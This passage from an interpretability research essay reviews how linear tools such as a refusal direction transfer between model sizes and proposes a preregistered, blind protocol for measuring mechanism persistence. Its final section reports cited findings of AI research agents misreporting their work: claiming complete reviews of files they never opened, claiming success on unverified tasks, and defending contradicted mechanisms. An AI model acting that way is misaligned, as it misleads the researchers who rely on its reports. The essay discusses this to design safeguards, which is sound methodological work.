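2. Run the source and target models on the same unlabelled prompts, and fit a linear map from the source's internal vectors to the target's.
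3. Send the refusal direction through the map, and add the result to the target's internal vectors while it answers harmless requests.
4. Compare the number of refusals with the number that the target's own refusal direction causes.

The final score is:

recovery = (effect of the carried tool − result with no tool) ÷ (effect of the target's own tool − result with no tool)

If a target normally refuses no harmless requests, but refuses 80% of them with its own direction and 60% with the carried one, recovery is 75%. The other two tools only read information from the model. One scores possible answers for correctness, and the other classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

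Recovery depended mainly on the prompts used to fit the map. The table gives averages for refusal and for two tests of correctness, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
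| Ordinary questions plus prompts like those the tool works on | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| No map: random direction in the target | 1% | −150% | −6% |

A negative figure means that the carried tool's answers were worse than the model's unaided answers. The sentiment tool showed the same pattern, with 81.7% accuracy under the second map and 89.6% under the third, compared with 89.5% for the targets' own tools.

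Model size hardly affected how well the refusal direction transferred once the map had suitable data, and adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions was enough to provide that. The direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had 101% of the native effect in the 70-billion-parameter model, and the reverse transfer had 96%.

The jump from 16% to 88% on ARC-Challenge shows that a transfer can fail because of the map rather than the tool. The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, but the correctness tool takes a question followed by a possible answer as input, and the map had not been trained on text in that form. A researcher who stopped at 16% would have wrongly reported that the tool barely transfers.

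However, the better maps may also make the refusal result look stronger than it is. A map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts uses the target's own internal vectors for both kinds, and the difference between those vectors is the target's refusal direction. Any source model that separates the two kinds of prompt could therefore produce roughly the right direction. Armstrong and colleagues built a refusal direction directly in the target from the same 32 prompts, with a recovery of 97%. They take the successful transfer as evidence that the mechanism corresponds across models. The 54% from ordinary questions is arguably better evidence, because that map was fitted without harmful prompts. Repeating the transfer from a source model with random weights would test this concern, which random directions don't.

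The correctness tool is less open to this objection. When Armstrong and colleagues tried to build it in the target from the same unlabelled ARC prompts, recovery was −14%, against 88% for the version carried over from the source, so the source must have supplied something that the target's unlabelled vectors didn't reveal. But they used the tool only to score answers, never to change the target's behaviour. The result therefore shows that the models represent correctness in similar ways, but not that they use it similarly.

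They also made several choices before taking the averages:

- Earlier work had already shown that a single direction can capture refusal and correctness, and sentiment is a standard case for a linear probe. The study doesn't test circuits or dictionary features, so success with these three tools can't be extended to mechanisms in general.
- A model counted as a target only if its own tool worked, since otherwise there is no effect to recover. Mistral-7B dropped out for refusal because it refused only 9% of harmful prompts to begin with, leaving 100 pairs. Two models dropped out for ARC-Challenge, leaving 90. Only TruthfulQA and sentiment used all 110.
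- In the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the native refusal direction did nothing at the standard depth, so they moved the whole test for that target to a later layer.

Excluding these targets is reasonable for measuring recovery, but a larger model without the mechanism has to count as a failure when measuring persistence. If all ten transfers into Mistral-7B had counted as failures, at most 100 of the 110 refusal transfers (91%) could have succeeded. The ARC exclusions matter less for persistence because the two excluded targets are the smallest of the 11 models, so nearly all the excluded pairs run from a larger model to a smaller one.

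Each model appears in up to 20 of the 110 pairs, so the pairs aren't equivalent to 110 independent tests either. Armstrong and colleagues allowed for this by resampling models instead of pairs, which made their confidence intervals two to three times wider. For ARC-Challenge with ordinary questions, the interval runs from −23% to 46%.

### Why the rates can't be averaged

| Study | Unit | Denominator | Comparison | Result | Remaining selection |
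|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Neuron | All 98,304 in GPT-2 medium | Five seeds, one size | 1.3% universal | Small models; one design |
| Dravid and colleagues | Neuron | All 98,304 in Pythia-410M | Two seeds, one size | 5% matched | Only models of matching size |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Dictionary feature | All 16,384 in one dictionary | 96 dictionaries, one language model | 75% average reappearance at cosine 0.7 | One layer; only what a dictionary can capture |
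| Trott | Development of one head type | All pairs of 36 models | Nine seeds at each of four sizes | Correlation of 0.99 within a size, 0.95 across sizes | Head type chosen as simple and useful |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Linear tool | 110 ordered pairs, or 90 to 100 where some targets dropped out | 11 models, 1B to 72B | Refusal 54% to 102%, ARC-Challenge 16% to 88% | Three tools suited to linear methods; targets whose own tool works |

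The results range from about 1% to 102%, but averaging them would be meaningless because the first three are shares of components, the fourth is a correlation between curves, and the last is the size of one effect relative to another. A recovery of 54% could come from every transfer half working or from half of them working fully, so it doesn't mean that 54% of mechanisms transferred.

Even the two neuron counts measure different things. In Pythia-160M, 1.26% of neurons pass the test used by Gurnee and colleagues, while about 9% pass the one used by Dravid and colleagues. Pooling the raw counts would be no better, because the studies with the most components would dominate the total. A hundred thousand neurons would outweigh three tools, even though a single tool may depend on thousands of neurons.

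Comparisons within a study are safer because the unit and the matching rule stay the same. Trott's 0.99 and 0.95 are directly comparable, and they suggest that model size affects the timing of previous-token attention only slightly more than seed does. Gurnee et al. and Dravid et al. could make a similar comparison for neurons by applying their matching rules to a small and a large Pythia model, and to two seeds of the small one.

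The neuron and feature counts include every component but compare only models of the same size, or dictionaries for the same model. The studies by Trott and by Armstrong and colleagues compare models of different sizes, but only for mechanisms the researchers had picked. None of the five studies in the table lists all of a small model's mechanisms and then looks for each one in a larger model, which is needed to measure a persistence rate.

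## Designing a study that estimates persistence without bias

To measure a persistence rate, researchers would have to list a small model's mechanisms without regard to which ones are likely to recur, look for each of them in a larger model, and report every result. Most of the techniques they need already exist in interpretability or in other fields such as epidemiology. The protocol below has eight steps, and researchers should make every choice it requires before anyone examines the larger model.

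### 1. Choose a sampling frame

The sampling frame is the full list from which the study draws its mechanisms. There are three realistic options.

| Frame | In its favour | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| All attention heads or all MLP neurons | The list is complete and needs no analysis. | Mechanisms made of several components, and the separate functions of a head that has more than one |
| All features of a learned dictionary | It includes features that are spread over many neurons. | Whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and how the model computes each feature |
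| The circuits behind predictions drawn at random from ordinary text | It comes closest to what researchers usually mean by a mechanism, and nobody picks the tasks. | Rarely used mechanisms, and predictions whose circuit nobody can work out |

Attention heads suit a first study because there is no dispute about which ones to list. A dictionary of features is a less stable sampling frame. About a quarter of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries failed to reappear when only the seed changed, so which features are listed depends partly on chance.

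Sampling mechanisms by drawing predictions from text favours those the model uses often. A mechanism that helps with 1 in 100 predictions is 100 times as likely to be sampled as one that helps with 1 in 10,000, so a plain average of the results gives a persistence rate weighted by use. Researchers could give every mechanism equal weight by dividing each result by how often the model uses the mechanism, but a few rare mechanisms would then dominate the estimate.

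A circuit can also contain more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* mixed two tasks in equal parts, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box, and searched an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for a single circuit. On a scale where 1 means a circuit does as well as the whole model, the mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuits found for each task alone did no better on that task (0.92 and 0.60) and failed on the other, where the addition circuit scored −0.17 and the box circuit 0.12. A high score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. The paper's remedy is to group the examples by which connections matter for each one, and then search for a circuit within each group. A persistence study could treat each group as one entry in the frame.

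A benchmark is a compromise that takes less work. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built one, *MIB*, to compare methods that locate circuits. They deliberately chose two tasks that researchers had studied extensively and two that they hadn't. This reduces the dependence on familiar circuits, but four hand-picked tasks are not a random sample. The small model also limits which tasks can be used. GPT-2 small gets 92% of the benchmark's indirect object sentences right, but at most 9% of the items in any other task.

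### 2. Sample within strata and reweight

Researchers can divide the frame into strata, such as simple and complex mechanisms, draw a fixed number at random from each, and weight the results by each stratum's true share. In the invented small model used earlier, 50 mechanisms are simple and 150 are complex. Suppose researchers draw 40 of each kind, and find 32 of the simple ones and 12 of the complex ones in the larger model:

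unweighted rate = (32 + 12) ÷ 80 = 55%

weighted rate = 0.25 × (32 ÷ 40) + 0.75 × (12 ÷ 40) = 42.5%

The unweighted rate is too high because simple mechanisms make up half of the sample but only a quarter of the population.

Drawing 20 simple and 60 complex mechanisms instead would remove the need to reweight and slightly reduce the margin of error on the overall rate, from about 11 percentage points to 10. Equal numbers give a smaller margin on the difference between the strata, 19 points instead of 21, so they are the better choice if the study is also meant to find out whether complexity affects persistence.

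Every entry in the sampling frame needs a complexity score before sampling, so the score must take little compute. One candidate is the number of components that automated attribution must include to recover 80% of the small model's performance. The score should come from the small model alone, since a score that used the larger model could already reflect whether the mechanism persisted. Dividing the frame by frequency of use as well as complexity would help separate their effects.

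### 3. Choose the model pairs

Pairs of models from an existing family such as Pythia have largely the same training data and design, and they are already trained. Researchers who train their own models can vary width or depth alone, or add a second attention design, but they can probably afford this only at small sizes.

The study also needs pairs of equal-sized models that differ only in seed, to show what match rate to expect when size stays the same. *PolyPythias* would supply these pairs. For any two of its sizes, it would also supply nine small-to-large pairs without using a model twice. However, its largest models have only 410 million parameters, so a study using only this suite would provide little evidence about frontier models.

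Repeating the study in a second family would show whether the result is specific to Pythia. In every family, if a larger model lacks an ability the small one has, the study should count it as a failure rather than drop it from the sample.

### 4. Register the rules

Preregistration means publishing a timestamped plan before collecting results. Méloux and colleagues list it among the reforms with which psychology and the social sciences answered their replication crisis. For a persistence study, the plan should state:

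- which axes have to correspond for two mechanisms to count as the same, for example function alone or function and relation;
- the numerical thresholds, and the models on which researchers set them;
- the sample size, and the number of attempts at each mechanism before the search stops;
- how to classify unclear cases.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* explains that numerical thresholds are valuable because a researcher whose result misses one can't quietly replace the claim with a weaker one. The paper credits three of its most useful results to failures its thresholds exposed. One was that attribution patching, the fast substitute for exact patching, correlated negatively with measured patching effects near the end of training.

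A plan can't anticipate every choice. In an experiment reported in *ForkSCOPE* (2026), AI agents analysed the same data. About a third of the 1,120 items recovered from their work fell outside a fixed list of analytical choices, and in one example an unlisted decision changed the conclusion. But a few choices may matter far more than the rest. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents tested six hypotheses on the same stock-market data, and most of the variation in their estimates came from a small number of decisions. A pilot on models outside the study could identify the most influential choices so that the plan can specify them.

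*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) offers a precedent from interpretability for handling experiments and analyses that come up after registration. It registered its interventions and main predictions, added two more experiments as timestamped amendments before running them, and labelled analyses added during revision as post hoc.

Registration has a weakness in this field, because anyone can download the larger model and try the search before writing the plan. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) address the same problem in research that uses language models to label data. They propose registering the whole procedure and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tested this with 11 configurations on tasks with no real effect, such as detecting AI-written peer reviews among reviews from 2020. About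 73% of the false findings on one model did not recur on the next release. In their own preregistered test, six of seven did not recur.

A persistence study could likewise set its rules using Pythia, then apply them to the next model family released in several sizes. The plan would have to define eligibility precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether a new family qualifies. Testing on a new family guards against thresholds tuned to particular models, but not against rules that are lenient for every model, such as always taking the top five heads.

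### 5. Discover separately, then match blind

Shao and colleagues used the small model's circuit to predict the large model's. This saves work, but the search then begins with the expected answer. In a blind design, separate teams analyse the two models:

1. Both teams receive the same predictions, drawn at random from ordinary text.
2. One team works out how the small model makes each prediction, and the other does the same for the large model. Neither sees the other's results.
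3. Both describe each mechanism on the same form: what information it uses, what it passes on, which components feed it, and what happens when they ablate it. They leave out model names and layer numbers, which would reveal the model's size.
4. A third team applies the registered standard to decide which descriptions match. Some of the pairs it receives are decoys, taken from unrelated predictions, so that researchers can count false matches.

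Suppose the teams receive 300 predictions. The small model gets 120 of them right, the large model gets 200 right, and for 72 predictions the matchers judge the two mechanisms to be the same. The apparent persistence rate is 72 ÷ 120 = 60%, and the apparent coverage rate is 72 ÷ 200 = 36%. Both rates give more weight to mechanisms used for more predictions. A mechanism that persists in the large model but is no longer used for the same prediction would count as a failure, so the researchers should state in their plan whether they intend this.

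The shared predictions matter because two independent samples would seldom contain both a mechanism and its counterpart. If the second team drew a random 10% of the large model's mechanisms, about nine out of ten true counterparts would be missing from its list, and persistence would look close to zero. Heads and dictionary features have no shared predictions to start from, so researchers would have to measure persistence by comparing a sample from the small model with everything in the large one. To measure coverage, they would have to compare a sample from the large model with everything in the small one.

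Comparisons on that scale need a very accurate matcher. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points made by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and applied it to 65,704 pairs. On 164 calibration pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94, a false-match rate of 3.2%. That rate is low enough when each mechanism has one candidate, but a matcher with the same rate would produce nearly eight false matches if it compared one mechanism with 240 unrelated ones.

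### 6. Measure the error rates and correct the result

Even a blind search misses some mechanisms and reports others that are absent. As before, the share m that it reports as found is s × p + f × (1 − p), where p is the share of mechanisms present, s the sensitivity and f the false-match rate. Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (m − f) ÷ (s − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use it to correct disease surveys for errors in the test.

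If a study finds 50 of 100 mechanisms, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-match rate of 0.05, the corrected persistence rate is (0.50 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 60%. With 60 mechanisms present, the search would find 48 of them and falsely report 2 of the 40 that are absent, which gives the observed total of 50.

The correction widens the margin of error. With 100 mechanisms, the margin on the raw 50% is about 10 points. Dividing by 0.75 turns this into 13 points, so the 95% range for the corrected rate is roughly 47% to 73%. That range treats s and f as exact, but researchers have to estimate them from calibration cases. With n mechanisms in the study, a calibration cases in which the mechanism is present and b in which it is absent, the formula that Edwards and colleagues give becomes:

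variance of p ≈ [m(1 − m) ÷ n + p² × s(1 − s) ÷ a + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f) ÷ b] ÷ (s − f)²

| Calibration cases | 95% range for the corrected rate of 60% |
|---|---|
| Error rates known exactly | 47–73% |
| 100 present, 100 absent | 45–75% |
| 20 present, 20 absent | 40–80% |

In this example, sensitivity contributes most of the extra uncertainty, so the mechanism should be present in about three-quarters of the calibration cases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes an adaptive way to choose the split.

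Too few calibration cases can make the corrected rate useless. In an HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues use as an example, 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants tested positive. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had three negative labels for one of its datasets, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

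The variance formula is only a rough guide with samples this small. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly because it uses a normal approximation, and that the other standard intervals it considers treat the error rates as known. The bootstrap is a safer method. It recalculates the result many times from random resamples of both the study cases and the calibration cases. If several mechanisms share a model pair, researchers should resample whole pairs, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did with whole papers.

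Calibration requires models whose mechanisms researchers already know. They can compile a program into a transformer with Tracr, or train a network to implement a chosen circuit, as Mueller and colleagues did for indirect object identification. But the sensitivity measured on these simple, planted circuits may not carry over to a large model, where redundancy can hide a mechanism. If sensitivity there is 0.60 instead of 0.80, a search will find only 38 of the 100 mechanisms in the example, and the corrected persistence rate will be 44% when the true rate is 60%.

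Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, documents this kind of error in a related setting, where one language model grades other models' answers. On biology questions, s − f for one grader was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. When Fiedler used a single calibration for both models, the corrected comparison ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. A persistence study should therefore measure its error rates separately at each model size.

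Two teams searching the large model independently can provide a partial check on sensitivity without planted circuits. If the first team finds 80 genuine mechanisms and the second finds 64 of those, the second team's sensitivity is about 80%. Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The estimate will be too high if both teams overlook the same difficult mechanisms.

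### 7. Set the sample size

For a 95% margin of error d, the number of independent mechanisms needed is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

This is largest when p is 0.5. A margin of 10 points then requires about 96 mechanisms.

Mechanisms from the same model pair are not independent, so the cluster formula used earlier for model families applies. If each pair supplies k mechanisms whose outcomes have correlation ρ, the sample must be 1 + (k − 1) × ρ times as large as it would be with independent mechanisms. With 11 mechanisms per pair and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 2, so the study needs about 192 mechanisms.

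| Mechanisms per pair | Pairs needed | Mechanisms in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 96 |
| 5 | 27 | 135 |
| 11 | 18 | 198 |
| 50 | 12 | 600 |

No number of mechanisms from a single pair of models would be enough. If the correlation between mechanisms is 0.1, they carry at most as much information as 10 independent ones, which gives a margin of error of 31 percentage points. A pilot would have to check the assumed correlation of 0.1.

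Detection errors increase the required sample size further. If s − f is 0.75, the study needs about 1.8 times as many mechanisms (1 ÷ 0.75²) to keep the same margin of error after correction. At 11 mechanisms per pair, that means about 340 mechanisms in 31 pairs, before allowing for uncertainty in the error rates.

### 8. Publish every outcome

Researchers should classify each mechanism in the sample as found, not found or undetermined. A mechanism is undetermined if the search ran out of attempts, a control failed or the matchers disagreed on a description. Suppose 50 of 100 mechanisms are found, 30 are not found and 20 are undetermined. Dropping the undetermined cases gives an apparent rate of 62.5% (50 of 80), while keeping them shows readers that the rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

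Because the registered sample is a fixed list, readers can check that every entry has a result. Kadu and colleagues similarly reported hypotheses that "did not survive" in an appendix. They had registered in advance that one of these would succeed only if it showed an effect beyond matched comparisons, on held-out data, and in a consistent direction across several combinations of model and task. Results too small for a paper could go on the platform that Lan and colleagues propose. Under its draft guidelines, researchers would test random or full slices of data and report negative cases.

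### Can AI agents make this affordable?

A study of 198 mechanisms requires 396 circuit analyses, because each mechanism must be analyzed in two models. The Chinchilla project took many months to analyze a single circuit, so people could hardly do this by hand. Second Look Research estimates that rerunning a published experiment on a new model costs at most $5,000, but that doesn't cover finding a circuit from scratch.

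The cost of using AI agents could vary widely. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) paid about $1.68 for each statistical analysis by an agent, so 396 analyses would cost about $665. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) allowed $3,000 in model fees for each open-ended project. At that rate, 396 projects would cost about $1.2 million, although their agents spent less than half of the allowance. Finding one circuit with a fixed method would probably cost between $1.68 and $3,000, plus computing time for the models under study.

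AI agents can already do experiments of this kind. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that proposes mechanisms, tests them and checks the results. The system found an attention head in Pythia-1B that the model uses to report what someone else believes. Zeroing that head cut accuracy on such questions from 86% to 34% and hardly affected predictions on ordinary text. The system also reproduced experiments from 16 published papers more reliably than Claude Code and an earlier AI-scientist system did.

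Two features that help Mechanist make discoveries would bias a count. It draws its hypotheses partly from a database of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms, so it starts from what researchers already know, much as a template search does. It also keeps revising the hypothesis or the experiment and trying again until a result looks reliable or its budget runs out. In a transfer test, this would mean repeating the search until it succeeds. Agents in a persistence study should get a fixed number of attempts and no such database. Even then they wouldn't be completely blind, because the language models behind them were probably trained on published work about Pythia.

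Training can make agents better at replication. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) turned 100 papers into 310 tasks. In each task, an agent has an hour to recreate a results figure removed from the paper. Their agent, Faraday, directs a separate coding agent. Another model judged Faraday's work better than that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks from a field outside Faraday's training. Faraday also took fewer shortcuts that made its results look better.

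A count of transfers depends especially on how agents handle null results, and the evidence on this is less encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. The agents did all the engineering and dropped attractive claims when their tests came out negative, but the tests were weak. One agent tried a few signals inside a model, found none that worked and concluded that no such signal existed, which one of the reviewers called "a huge leap". In a persistence study, that agent would record "not found" when the correct result is "undetermined". Developers have since released stronger models, so this may have improved.

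Agents also misreport how thoroughly they have searched. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of the reports on those runs they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. If an agent checked only half of a model's layers, missed the mechanism and reported no match, the study would wrongly count that as a failure to persist.

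Agents also report false successes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight tasks when verification confirmed none, and *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites evidence that research agents may defend mechanisms their own data contradict. Researchers should therefore use a program to determine from the logs which components an agent tested and whether the result passed the threshold, and ignore the agent's summary.

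The wording of the instructions can also bias the agents' conclusions. Miao and colleagues gave two groups of agents the same survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state, and a short statement of belief that was for immigration in one group and against it in the other. The groups tended to reach opposite conclusions. Across this and three other questions, 86% of the analyses passed a review for major errors, so checking each report separately would not have revealed the bias. The groups' results were almost the same in the first of ten rounds and drifted apart as the agents chose what to try next. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that changing the underlying language model also shifts the conclusions. The instructions for a persistence study should therefore not mention whether mechanisms usually persist, and the analyses should be divided among several language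 models.

Agents can do part of the checking. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and 10 by humans, and found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of them. The paper's checking agent, which reruns the code, caught 67 of the 87 failures that human experts identified and another 51 that the experts missed. When the agent could not run code, its agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45%. The experts, three of the paper's authors, took an average of 2.2 hours per project. At that pace, checking all 396 analyses would take about 870 hours, but checking a random tenth would take under 90, which a small team could manage.

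### The objection that no neutral list exists

A critic could say that such a study fails at the first step, because researchers have to infer a network's mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues argue that, for many questions in interpretability, the available observations fit more than one explanation. They cite exhaustive studies of toy networks in which several incompatible explanations fit the same behaviour. If the same is true of large models, two teams could give different but equally good accounts of one computation, and the matchers would record a failed transfer.

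Mechanisms in general have no single persistence rate, but a rate for a stated sampling frame has a definite meaning. For example, anyone with the registered test can check what share of the heads in Pythia-70M have a functional counterpart in Pythia-410M. Rates for different frames can differ without either being wrong, just as a town's count of households differs from its count of people. If the persistence rate were about 60% for heads, dictionary features and circuits alike, the choice of frame would hardly matter, but if it were 20% for neurons and 80% for circuits, readers would have to decide which of the two their question is about.

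Two teams can also analyse the same small model separately to measure how much the ambiguity of explanations lowers the match rate. The share of their descriptions that match is the highest rate to expect between a small and a large model, as with repeated extractions of a circuit.
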